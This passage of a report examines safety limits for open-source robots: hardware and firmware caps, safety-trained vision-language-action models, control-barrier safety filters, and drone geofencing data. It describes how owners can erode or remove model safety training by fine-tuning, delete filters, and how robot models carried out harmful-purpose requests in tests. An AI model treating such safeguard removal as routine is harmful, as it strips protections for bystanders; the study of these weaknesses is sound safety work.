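A robot also takes time to release somebody it has clamped. *SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping tests on a parallel robot, which has several legs that move one platform and can trap a hand between them. The robot was programmed to detect a clamp and open up, but this took as long as 300 milliseconds, so a person would have been pinched for that time even though the robot was working as intended. In one test the force dropped almost to zero after 100 milliseconds and then rose again because the release was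 incomplete.

### Where a limit can live

A force or speed limit can be built into the motors and gears, the power supply, the motor firmware or the host software (the programs on the robot's main computer).

Motor size and gearing limit both torque and speed. For a given motor, doubling the gear ratio roughly doubles the force and halves the top speed, so getting more of both takes a bigger motor or more current. Low ratios also let a person or an obstacle push the joint back, which is why Kim and colleagues chose gears of about 1:10, where many factory-style arms use about 1:100. On the Berkeley robot, a builder can print and fit gears with a different ratio in an afternoon, if the plastic is strong enough.

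The battery's voltage caps top speed. AGILOped's designers put two 26.1-volt batteries in series to get the highest possible speed from the motors. At 48 volts, an unloaded joint turns at 11.5 radians per second, so the foot of a straight leg about 0.62 m long could move at around 7 m/s. With one battery, the foot could still reach roughly 4 m/s, well above the 0.8 m/s or so that the formula allows for a kick to the shin if the leg's moving mass is 3.5 kg. Lowering the voltage also does little to prevent pinning, because a stalled motor needs very little voltage to push hard.

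Some makers use firmware to limit motors to less than the hardware can deliver. HEBI, which makes robot actuators, lets its motors run on up to 48 volts but limits their performance in firmware to what they would deliver at 36 volts. On an open robot, this kind of cap lasts until somebody loads different firmware or replaces the driver board. Chi and colleagues mention three other boards that would work in their actuator. A builder who installs one as a repair accidentally loses the old torque cap unless she enters it again.

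The accuracy of a current cap also depends on the conversion from current to torque. Kim and colleagues found the motor vendor's figures for this conversion inaccurate. They fixed each type of actuator to a printed frame, had it push on an ordinary electronic scale, and recorded the torque at a range of currents. Any builder can repeat this test, and should do so before relying on a current cap.

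Host software can limit quantities that a motor board cannot calculate, such as the speed of the hand through the room. Each board has data only from its own joint, while the main computer has all the joint angles. But a new controller may leave these limits out, and the owner can delete them at any time.

| Where the limit is | What it caps best | After a new controller | After new motor firmware | After a rebuild |
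| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor size and gearing | Torque and speed | Holds | Holds | Lost if motor or gears change |
| Battery voltage | Top speed | Holds | Holds | Lost if the battery changes |
| Motor firmware | Torque at each joint | Holds | Lost unless re-entered | Lost with a new board; otherwise stays, perhaps at the wrong value |
| Host software | Speed of a hand or foot | Lost unless copied over | Usually holds | Stays, perhaps at the wrong value |

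When a factory measures contact forces, DGUV's guide lets it rely only on limits that are proper safety functions. The factory has to switch off any other limits or assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach. The guide also requires that nobody be able to change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. No fully open robot can meet that requirement, because it is designed to let its owner change everything. The worst-case rule still makes sense for such a robot, though. If the Berkeley robot is going to a school, its builder should work out what the hardware could do without the software caps, then decide whether smaller motors or a lower battery voltage would be enough for the job.

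### When the robot changes and the limit does not

ISO's 2025 standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, load and task, can be validated. A force or speed limit can therefore become wrong when the tool, load or task changes, even if nobody has touched the limit.

Payload is the simplest case. If the arm with 1 kg of moving parts and a cap of 2.0 m/s picks up a 1 kg bottle, its effective mass rises from 0.5 to 1.5 kg. At the same speed it would hit a free hand with about 350 N instead of 280 N, so the cap should drop to about 1.6 m/s to keep the force at 280 N. If the hand were against a table, the force would rise by a factor of 1.7.

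A longer link makes impacts at the tip worse and slow pinning there gentler. Suppose a builder caps a joint at 6.5 radians per second, so that a hand 0.3 m from the axis moves at up to 2.0 m/s. If she doubles the link's length, the hand can reach 3.9 m/s and the impact force doubles to about 560 N, without counting the added weight. The pinning force from a 20 Nm torque drops from 67 N to 33 N. But a longer link takes more torque to lift, so she will probably raise the torque cap, which increases the pinning force near the joint.

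Changing a robot's tool can make a force limit inadequate even if the force stays the same. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, the compliance officer at Universal Robots, asked about a force-limited robot holding a knife: "is this an acceptable collaborative application?" The limits are based on contact with blunt, slightly rounded surfaces, so staying under 140 N with a rubber gripper doesn't show whether a robot is safe with a blade or a soldering iron.

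DGUV tells factories to repeat force measurements after a change of parts or program, and lists wear, crashes and repairs as other reasons the forces may change. Owners of open robots change parts and programs often. A builder who retrains her walking controller every week would have to measure again every week, unless she tested at the maximum torque the motors can produce under a current cap in the driver boards. A new controller cannot exceed that torque, but it can still swing a limb faster, so she also needs a speed cap on the boards.

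## Building safety into a downloadable robot model

A torque cap limits how hard an arm can push, but the controller determines where the arm goes, what it picks up and how close it gets to people. In general-purpose robots the controller is increasingly a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Many of these models are free to download. Their developers could train them to behave safely before release, so every owner gets the safe behaviour without setting anything up. Alternatively, the owner can put a safety filter between the model and the motors to correct the model's commands without changing the model itself.

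### From camera image to movement

As Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, modern VLAs have three parts. An image encoder converts each camera picture into lists of numbers, one list for each small patch. A language model combines these with the instruction (such as "pick up the red block") and often with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder converts the result into commands, such as a speed for the hand or a torque for each joint.

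Some decoders choose the numbers one at a time from a fixed list, as a chatbot chooses its next word, so they take longer when the robot has more joints. Others output all the numbers in one pass, or start from random noise and refine it into a movement. Many models output a chunk, a short series of future movements, from a single set of images. Chunks make the motion smoother, but the robot may take longer to respond if somebody steps in front of it halfway through a chunk.

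Developers train the image encoder and language model on pictures and text from the internet, then train the model further (fine-tune it) on recordings of robots doing tasks. The largest shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. During fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the recorded movements. Safety is not a separate goal, so the model learns whatever care the people steering the robots took.

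New open robot models come out every few months. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), a July update to its robot-learning library, added MolmoAct2, EO-1, EVO1 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. It also added VLA-JEPA, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict what will happen before they act. *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK* compares four of these models, trained on the same data and run on the same real arm. GR00T N1.7 got the strongest results. Safety researchers still mostly test slightly older open models, such as OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5.

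A chatbot can decline a harmful request, but Karne and Balaji (2026) point out in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that a VLA cannot, because it outputs only actions. They gave π0.5 five simulated kitchen tasks and attached either a harmless or a harmful reason to each. The model completed 97% of the harmless requests and 95% to 97% of the harmful ones.

### Training safe behaviour into the model

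The best-known attempt to train safety into a VLA is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a robot in simulated homes find an object, pick one up, or find and fetch one. They took a model trained by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and earns a reward for finishing it.

They also charged the model a cost whenever it broke a safety rule. The rules covered five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down objects balanced on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Training then maximised

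reward − λ × (cost − budget)

where λ is a weight that the training procedure raises while the cost is over budget and lowers when it is under. The researchers set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, their main baseline, ran up. FLaRe also uses reinforcement learning but rewards only task success.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Violation cost per run, FLaRe | Violation cost per run, SafeVLA |
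| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the total safety cost fell by 84%, and the success rate rose slightly. The safe behaviour did not depend on the task going well. When the researchers set almost impossible tasks, FLaRe's safety cost was about 72 per run and the safety-trained model's was about 2.

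The model's safety depended heavily on the scenes it was trained in. When the researchers trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its violation cost when finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. None of the five hazards involves a person, so the results don't show whether such a robot would avoid hitting a child. The only real-world test was a pick-up task on a pair of robot arms, which avoided obstacles as they had in simulation. *ShieldVLA* (2026), a newer method, reports a violation cost 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's across five benchmarks.

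A model can also learn to respond to unsafe instructions with a refusal movement. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers generated examples of this and mixed them with an equal number of safe demonstrations during fine-tuning. They also tried a method that leaves the model unchanged, in which a separate vision-language model checks the instruction and the camera image and makes the arm hold still if it judges the task unsafe.

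### What is left after training for a new body

An owner who downloads a safety-trained model usually has to train it again because, for example, a decoder made for a seven-joint arm does not produce commands for a robot with 22 joints. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ready-made models almost never completed simulated household tasks safely, and that fine-tuning raised the share of safe completions to between 7.5% and 29.8%. The owner records demonstrations on her own robot and fine-tunes the model on them, which changes the weights that hold the safe behaviour.

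Studies disagree about how much a model forgets in this process. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model's score on questions about pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after it was trained only on robot movements. Mixing picture questions into the training did not prevent the damage. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when a model learned from one set of real robot recordings after another. But it also cites work in which large pretrained models kept their skills well, especially when a little of the old data was mixed in. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that forgetting is a smaller problem than people expect.

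These papers measured skills and general knowledge, not safe behaviour. Karne and Balaji came closer by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to separate instructions with a harmful purpose from harmless ones. On the general models that developers used to build π0.5, the classifier scored 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After robot training the score fell by up to 0.20, with the largest drops when the instruction only implied the harm. This is weak evidence that robot training erases the information, which may survive in a form that a simple classifier misses. Still, a builder shouldn't assume that a safety property of the downloaded model survives her fine-tuning.

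She could try to restore the safe behaviour by recording only safe demonstrations. Peng and colleagues tried this with 8,000 demonstrations of 200 simulated household tasks, more than any hobbyist could record, and used an automatic checker to reject unsafe recordings. Among runs in which the robot engaged with the task, the share that broke a safety rule fell from 54% to 21% for π0.5. Across the models they fine-tuned, 21% to 42% of such runs still broke a rule, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate the violations.

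Even behaviour that remains unchanged may be wrong for the new robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that developers have to work out spatial limits again for each robot's geometry, sensor calibration, payload and tool. A model that learned to pass 5 cm from a vase with a short gripper may knock it over with a longer one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can deliberately disable the safeguards of downloadable AI models by retraining them on harmful examples. This finding is about AI models in general, but it probably holds for robot models too.

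### A filter between model and motors

*VLSA* (2025) argues against relying on training for safety, because training makes safety a "soft objective", a penalty that the model trades against success, and enforces no boundary while the robot runs. VLSA instead adds a safety filter to an unchanged model. The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit and restricts how fast that margin may shrink.

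The simplest case has one dimension. Let d be the distance between the robot and a person, and d_min the smallest distance the builder will accept. The margin is h = d − d_min, and the robot is safe as long as h does not go below zero. If the two approach each other at speed v, the margin shrinks at rate v. The filter lets it shrink only in proportion to what is left:

v ≤ a × h = a × (d − d_min)

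If the robot always approaches as fast as this limit allows, then dh/dt = −a × h, so h(t) = h(0) × e^(−at). Because h keeps falling but never reaches zero, the robot never comes closer than d_min. The constant a sets how late the robot may slow down.

With a = 2 per second and d_min = 0.5 m, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.6 m. The filter compares this limit with the speed the model commands and passes on the lower of the two. If the model commands 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, the filter changes nothing. The limit applies to the closing speed, so the person's movement counts too. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must be stationary when they are 1 m apart and back away when they are closer than that.

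A real robot has many limits at once, for example one for each part of an arm and each obstacle. The filter looks for the command closest to the model's that satisfies all of them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as quick to compute and "minimally invasive". Unlike training, a filter can also enforce limits that nobody thought of until the model was finished. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) added limits on collisions, joint angles and balance to a controller already trained to move a simulated Unitree G1.

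*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) argues that rules expressed in language cannot guarantee safe contact, and that a certified low-level filter is the part that limits the force.

### When the filter's numbers are wrong

The proof above holds only if the filter receives the true distance and the robot can slow down as quickly as the formula requires. The filter therefore needs the robot's position and shape, the position of every person nearby, and the robot's true mass. The Berkeley robot has no camera, so a builder would have to add a sensor first.

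A change to the robot can make any of these numbers wrong. If she prints a forearm 10 cm longer and leaves the old length in the settings, the filter will stop the hand 40 cm from a person instead of 50 cm. If she remounts the camera and it now overestimates distances by 20 cm, the filter will allow 0.6 m/s at a true distance of 0.6 m, three times the intended speed.

A change in mass is harder to notice. Suppose a 16 kg robot can brake with a force of 40 N, an invented figure. It slows at 2.5 m/s², so from 2 m/s it needs 0.8 m to stop. If it starts braking 1.5 m from a person, it stops 0.7 m away. If the owner adds 8 kg of batteries and tools, the same force slows the robot at only 1.7 m/s², and the stopping distance grows to 1.2 m. The robot then stops 0.3 m from the person, closer than the 0.5 m that the filter is supposed to guarantee.

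No error message appears in any of these cases, because the filter still calculates with the old numbers and every limit appears to be met. The owner can catch the problem by driving the robot at a cardboard box at full speed and measuring where it stops. She should repeat the test after every change to the body, as a factory repeats its measurements of contact force.

### Safety checks in LeRobot Humanoid

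LeRobot Humanoid, the open pair of legs that Hugging Face released in May 2026, comes with deployment software that calibrates the joints, reads their state, sends commands and runs safety checks. The software can drive either the real robot or a simulated one, so builders can test a new controller in simulation first. In the release announcement, Hugging Face does not list the safety checks, but it tells builders to start with low-gain testing. At low gain, the joints correct errors only weakly, so a bad command causes a gentle push instead of a violent one.

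UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, the documentation of another open project, describes a program between the controller and the motor drivers that keeps each joint within a permitted range and limits how quickly its target may change. The program also triggers a fault if the body tilts too far or messages stop arriving, and an operator's button removes all torque at once. These checks protect well against a controller that makes the robot jerk or fall over, but none of them measures the distance to a person, so a robot could pass them all while walking into somebody. The documentation also warns that its example for the Unitree G1 is a prototype and lacks the safety loop that a production robot needs.

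In open projects like these, the limits usually come from a settings file that the owner can edit. PlaCo, an open library for controlling robots, takes its torque limits from the file describing the robot unless the user overrides them, according to its documentation, *Joint, velocity and torque limits*. The library leaves both torque and speed limits off until the user enables them. A beginner who copies an example program may therefore run a robot without these limits unintentionally.

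LeRobot Humanoid includes a tool that replays recordings from the real robot in simulation and adjusts the simulator until the two match. Hugging Face provides it to make training more realistic, but an owner could also run it after a rebuild to see whether the robot still moves as expected from its description file. A large mismatch would be a good reason to check the filter's settings too.

### Which users each method helps

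Determined users can get around both filters and safety training. They can easily delete a filter from open code, and they can either retrain a model to remove its safety training or download one that never had any. Because a downloaded model runs on the owner's computer, its developer also cannot cut off access as a company hosting a model could.

A filter is the better choice for a careful user, provided that she enters the right numbers and keeps them up to date. It works with any model, so she can keep it when she changes models. Safety training is still useful for things that are hard to write as a formula, such as not setting a glass down on the edge of a table.

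The effect of these safeguards is hardest to judge for careless users. They cannot switch off trained behaviour in a settings menu, though they can wear it away by fine-tuning the model on sloppy recordings. A filter is easy to switch off, and they may want to do so because it can interfere with the robot's work. *VLA-Stem* (2026) found that small safety corrections near the moment of grasping often break up the movement and make the robot miss the object. Large detours around obstacles can leave the arm in positions far from the movements the model learned, and it then struggles to finish the task.

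The formula from earlier in this report, in which a control prevents a fraction e × (1 − r) of a group's harm, allows a rough comparison between trained behaviour and a filter. Peng and colleagues measured a fall in rule-breaking from 54% to 21% in simulation, which corresponds to an e of about 0.61 if rule-breaking in simulation is a fair stand-in for harm. Suppose that careless users never lose the trained behaviour (r = 0) and that a correctly set filter prevents 95% of the harm (e = 0.95). The filter then prevents more harm than the trained behaviour until the users who switch it off account for about 36% of the group's harm. In the factories that DGUV surveyed, people had defeated the safeguards on 27% of machines, which is uncomfortably close to that figure.

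Combining training with a safety filter would help most if the training also made the filter less annoying. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) works on this by using varied demonstrations to prepare a model to run behind a safety filter. If the model recovers smoothly after the filter corrects it, a careless owner has less reason to switch the filter off.

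## Keeping a robot out of forbidden places

A safety filter keeps a robot away from people and obstacles that its sensors detect. Designers can use a geofence for places that should be off limits even when empty, such as the top of a staircase or the airspace beside a runway. Nearly all the evidence on geofences comes from drones. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, began geofencing its drones in 2013. In January 2025 it replaced its flight blocks with warnings in the United States.

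### From position to response

While the machine moves, geofencing software repeatedly compares its position, supplied by a satellite receiver or another sensor, with a map of forbidden areas. These areas are usually circles or polygons, sometimes with a height limit. If the machine is inside one or near its edge, the software shows a message, blocks takeoff or stops the machine.

The response has to begin before the machine reaches the boundary, because the position is never exact and braking takes time. The margin should be at least

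m = p + v × t + v² / 2a

where p is the positioning error, v the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. Take a drone flying at 15 m/s with a 5 m positioning error, a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s² (all invented figures). It needs 5 + 7.5 + 22.5 = 35 m.

Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe the four types of zone that DJI was using in 2018:

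| Zone | What the pilot met | How to fly anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | A message | Keep flying |
| Enhanced Warning | A message and a block | Dismiss the block in the app |
| Authorization | A message and a block | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | A message and a block | Ask DJI to unlock it |

Around an airport, the Restricted Zone had an inner circle where drones could not fly. Outside the circle, DJI set a ceiling that started at 20 m and rose outwards at 15 degrees for up to a mile. At 500 m from the circle, the ceiling was about 154 m, already above the 400 feet (122 m) that US rules generally allow. The app alerted the pilot 100 m before the zone, which gave less than seven seconds' warning if the drone was flying straight towards it at 15 m/s.

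A geofence also depends on an accurate map. DJI drew Warning Zones with a radius of a tenth of a mile around three heliports in downtown Tampa, Florida, but the zones were not always centred on the landing pads. A drone could therefore come close to a helicopter before the drone's pilot saw any warning message.

Temporary restrictions are even harder. According to the helicopter magazine HeliOps, when a wildfire broke out, the FAA had to declare a restriction before the manufacturer could enter it into its system and send the update to operators. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* describes an early attempt to speed this up by giving DJI and two mapping companies fire locations in near real time.

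### What radio sensors recorded

DJI also made a receiver, AeroScope, that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and logs the drone's position and height. Wallace and colleagues mounted one on a commercial building in Tampa for 19 days in February and March 2018. After discarding 62 records that had no location or came from elsewhere, they had 258 detections of 77 drones.

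Wallace and colleagues found no detections in Restricted Zones and two in Authorization Zones. Enhanced Warning Zones, where pilots could dismiss the block themselves, had 129, half of the total. Warning Zones had 227, or 88% (the zones overlap, so one flight can count in several). They concluded that a geofence deters pilots only if it restricts the flight. The height records fit this conclusion. In 47 detections the drone flew above the legal limit of 400 feet. One reached 1,606 feet, but none exceeded the 1,640-foot maximum that DJI had programmed.

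Part of the contrast between zones may have nothing to do with the geofence. Wallace and colleagues did not adjust for how much of the city each type of zone covered, or for how many people would have wanted to fly there. More than a third of the detections were near single-family houses, and few people live next to a runway. Half of the detections also does not mean half of the pilots, although the paper's wording implies that it does. One drone could produce many records, because changing a battery or flying behind a building could start a new one. Some of the flights in Warning Zones may also have been legal.

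The same group repeated the exercise at Daytona Beach, Florida, in May 2018. AVweb, an aviation news site, reports that they logged 192 flights by 73 DJI drones in 13 days and again found that pilots were little deterred by zones that only gave warnings or were easy to override. One drone was at 90 feet, a quarter of a nautical mile from a runway's approach path, seconds after an aircraft had come in to land. The researchers recommended linking DJI's fences to FAA approvals, so that a pilot with permission would receive an unlock code.

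A 2019 study at Daytona Beach checked whether drones flying near airports had FAA approval. The FAA grants most of these approvals through an automated system called LAANC, often within moments. In 30 days the study detected 271 flights, and only 19 (7%) matched an approval for that time and place, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. About a third of the flights were too high. DJI's flight blocks were in force at the time, but they followed DJI's own zones and did not check whether a pilot had approval.

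The largest dataset from before the 2025 change is in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a university alliance that the FAA funds. Between November 2023 and November 2024, ASSURE's sensors picked up Remote ID, the signal that drones must broadcast to identify themselves and give their position. The study compared flights near three airports with LAANC approvals and with the altitude ceilings that the FAA sets for each grid square of airspace around an airport.

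| Airport | Flights inside the grid | Flights above the ceiling | Broadcasts sent from above the ceiling | Flights matching an approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 53% | 72% | Unclear |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 48% | 89% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 26% | 38% | 32% |

The figures for Columbus are inconsistent, because 33 matches out of 409 flights is 8%, not the reported 19%. At Daytona Beach, the share of flights with a matching approval was far higher than in 2019. Pilots may have become more law-abiding, but the sensors had also changed, and owners of drones that broadcast Remote ID may well be more careful than other owners. Flights without a match were not necessarily illegal, since the FAA also grants permission in ways that LAANC does not record.

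The researchers also looked at a temporary flight restriction that the FAA imposed over Indianapolis for a VIP visit on 24 July 2024. Their sensors covered only one of its three areas and detected two drones there during the two-and-a-half-hour ban. One had a clear view of the protected site, and the researchers suspected that it belonged to the police. The other was in a poor position for security work and worried them slightly more. Near Terre Haute, they traced a flight from a fast-food restaurant over a federal prison and then the county jail. DJI's system blocked flights around prisons at the time, so if this was a DJI drone, either its pilot had got past the block or the map had a gap.

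### DJI turns its blocks into warnings

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its own US map with FAA data and turned its no-fly zones into Enhanced Warning Zones, where pilots see an alert they can dismiss. Before the change, half of the detections in Tampa were in zones of this type.

DJI gave several reasons on its company blog. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had required geofencing in more than a decade. Remote ID and LAANC did not exist when the fence began. The company's old map followed an international standard that did not always agree with the FAA's. A pilot with instant approval through LAANC could still have to apply to DJI and wait for staff to unlock the zone, which was a serious problem for rescue services.

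No US rule required the fence. After near misses at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed making geofencing mandatory in every drone sold in the US, but Fortune (2015) reported that the bill had stalled and that the industry seemed willing to act on its own. Because the control was voluntary, DJI was free to remove the blocks, and it did so with a software update.

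Some critics suspected a political motive because the change came ten days after the US government took a step towards banning DJI's drones (Moore, *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*). DJI denied this and said it had planned the update for months. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, made a more substantive criticism. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic fences had contributed significantly to aviation safety (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules.

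Adam Welsh, DJI's head of public policy, argues in NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* that people with bad intentions would have disabled the geofence anyway. He is probably right about determined users, but Schulman was worried about people who enter a restricted area by accident, and a block stops most of them. The Tampa results support Schulman's view for this group.

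DJI's complaint about delays has merit, since a geofence that stops a fire department with a valid permit gives careful users a reason to want it removed. The unlock codes that the Embry-Riddle researchers proposed in 2018 would have addressed much of this complaint while keeping the block for everyone else. DJI does not discuss that option in its post.

### Counting what happened next

ASSURE's researchers predicted that the change would lead to more flights into protected areas, but they could not test this because their flight data ended two months before the change. The evidence since then is limited.

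ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* summarises the first year of a follow-up project, which ran from November 2024 to December 2025, and reports no finding on DJI's fence. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes the project's network of 166 sensors at 64 locations. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes the result that 58% of operations inside the FAA's grids were above the ceiling. DroneXL treats this as the kind of violation that DJI's fence used to prevent.

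The earlier data do not support him. While the blocks were still on, 62% of the broadcasts from Columbus, Daytona Beach and Terre Haute combined came from above the ceiling. The comparison is rough, because the later figure comes from many more places and may count operations differently. But DJI's old geofence was evidently not keeping drones below the FAA's ceilings.

The FAA also counts drone sightings near airports, most of them reported by pilots. The figures from April 2025 onwards come from *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). The two earlier figures come from Drone Industry Review (2025), a less reliable source.

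| Quarter | Sightings | DJI's US fence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2024 | 327 | Blocks |
| January to March 2025 | 411 | Warnings from 13 January |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | Warnings |
| July to September 2025 | 532 | Warnings |
| October to December 2025 | 304 | Warnings |
| January to March 2026 | 320 | Warnings |
| April to June 2026 | 601 | Warnings |

The doubling in Magill's headline is mostly seasonal, since people fly more in spring and summer. Compared with the same months of 2024, sightings were 26% higher in the first quarter after the change and slightly lower a year later. That does not fit well with a large, lasting effect. Sightings averaged about 155 a month in 2025, close to the 147 a month that Wallace and colleagues give for 2016, when the blocks were on and Americans owned fewer drones.

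Sighting reports are a crude measure, though. At Daytona Beach, people reported five sightings in the first nine months of 2024, while ASSURE's sensors detected 161 flights above the ceiling between February and August alone. Some sightings may not involve a drone. *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* (Khan, 2026) describes an airline pilot who reported a possible collision at about 3,000 feet on the way into Kennedy in June 2026. Inspectors found no sign that the aircraft had hit anything. If the geofence had been stopping a few dozen dangerous flights a year near airports, their return would probably not be noticeable in these counts.

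Wildfires offer another comparison. *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service article (Avitt, 2026), reports 218 drone sightings over fires in 2025, against 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of the 218 came from two fires in Los Angeles in January, and NBC 7 had counted 168 at those fires before DJI removed its blocks. The other 34 are still nearly double the earlier average of about 18 a year. That could be because the blocks were gone, or because it was a bad year and people were looking harder after Los Angeles.

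Many pilots still fly drones where they should not. US federal air marshals had seized more than 300 drones at World Cup events by 23 June 2026 (Daleo 2026, *World Cup Matches Contend With Hundreds of Rogue Drones, Officials Say*). One man faces charges after trying to film a church in Houston with a drone (Skores 2026, *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*). An up-to-date block might well have stopped him, but there is no similar tournament from the years when DJI still blocked flights to compare with.

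DJI made a similar change in the European Union in 2024 and reported "no evidence of increased risk" in its blog post, but gave no data. German air traffic control counted 145 disruptions by drones around the country's airports in the first half of 2026, according to *2026 schon 145 unerlaubte Drohneneinflüge* (2026) on the aviation site aero.de, but little can be learned about the fence from that figure without a count from before 2024. A better test would be to return sensors to Tampa and Daytona Beach and count flights inside the old Restricted Zones.

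### The collision with a firefighting plane

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a small DJI drone hit a Canadian water-dropping plane that was fighting the Palisades Fire with two crew members aboard. The Justice Department says the drone's pilot had launched it from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flown it at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. The plane landed safely with a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. Repairs cost at least $65,169, and NBC 7 reports that all firefighting flights stopped for half an hour and the plane was out of service for four days.

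People have cited the crash as a reason to keep the blocks, but DJI had not yet removed them when it happened. Either the fence failed to stop this drone or the drone never crossed it, and accounts differ on which. Avitt writes that the drone was violating a temporary flight restriction. Moore, who writes for a US pilots' association and dates the collision to 8 January, thinks the fence may have been irrelevant because the plane's path that day seems to have stayed outside the restricted areas. The Justice Department says restrictions near the fires were in force, but that doesn't establish where the two aircraft collided.

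A drone inside a restricted area may not have received the update. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes a warning that the fence depended heavily on real-time connectivity. Fencing off a permanent site such as a runway is much easier than fencing off a new fire. The 168 incursions at the Los Angeles fires also suggest that the system worked poorly for new restrictions, though some of those drones may not have been DJI models.

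### Fences on open autopilots

DJI chose the map of forbidden areas and the drone's response for all its customers. The owner of a home-built drone makes both choices if it is flown by an open autopilot program. ArduPilot, a widely used open autopilot, includes a geofence that is off until the owner enables it. The owner then sets a radius, a maximum height or a polygon, and picks a response, from a message to an automatic landing. ArduPilot has no built-in list of airports or prisons to avoid.

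Such a fence mainly protects the owner. A farmer may draw one around his field so that a software fault or a lost radio link does not carry the drone onto a road. He has good reason to keep it on, and he knows the field better than any company does. But his fence does not protect an airport he has never heard of, and Schulman was worried about pilots like that. A project could ship a map of airports with the fence switched on by default, and many owners would probably leave it on, as most drivers do with lane departure warnings. Owners who disliked it could remove it from their own copy.

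Nobody seems to have measured how many owners use these fences. AeroScope detected only DJI drones, and DroneXL points out that the newer data also omits home-built drones that do not broadcast Remote ID. The Tampa figures therefore cannot show how people behave when they set the fence themselves.

One advantage of open fences is that owners can keep them after the project drops them, either by staying on the old version or by using a fork if someone maintains one. By contrast, when DJI changed its policy, the blocks disappeared for all US customers who installed the update.

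### Fencing a robot indoors

A walking robot needs the same four steps, but satellite positioning rarely works well inside a building. The robot has to locate itself by comparing camera images or laser scans with a stored map of the rooms, and moved furniture can cause errors. It can also estimate its position from its own steps, but small errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance walked, it is off by a metre after 50 m, which is more than the width of most doorways.

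Positioning error matters more for a slow robot than for a fast drone. Suppose a robot walks at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1 m/s² and has a positioning error of 30 cm. The margin formula gives 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.125, or about 53 cm, and more than half of that is positioning error. In a corridor one metre wide with forbidden rooms on both sides, the margins overlap and the robot cannot move. With an error of 5 cm, the margin shrinks to about 28 cm and leaves a strip 45 cm wide down the middle. A builder who wants a usable indoor fence should therefore spend money on better positioning before better brakes.

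The fence also has to stop the robot safely. A drone can hover at the boundary and a wheeled robot can stop, but a two-legged robot falls over if the fence cuts its motor power, perhaps down the stairs it was supposed to avoid. The fence should trigger a command to stand still and cut power only in emergencies. The builder must also decide what the robot does when it loses track of its position. Standing still is safer than continuing to move, but if the robot gets lost and freezes every time somebody moves a chair, a careless owner will be tempted to turn the fence off.

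Inside her own home, the owner can draw the map, as the farmer can for his field. She knows where the stairs and the stove are, and she would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Mapping is harder when the robot goes somewhere else. Drone makers can download official airspace data, but no authority publishes a map of the rooms in a school or hospital that robots must not enter. The school could draw one, but it would have to get the map onto every visiting robot in a usable format and update it whenever a room's use changed. This was difficult even for wildfires, where the FAA and the Interior Department both supplied data.

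For a fixed place like a staircase, a physical barrier is often better than a geofence. A stair gate or a locked door needs no map or positioning, and it stops any robot that cannot climb or open it, even if the robot's software has no geofence. The builder can reserve geofences for places where a barrier would get in people's way, such as the edge of a play area.

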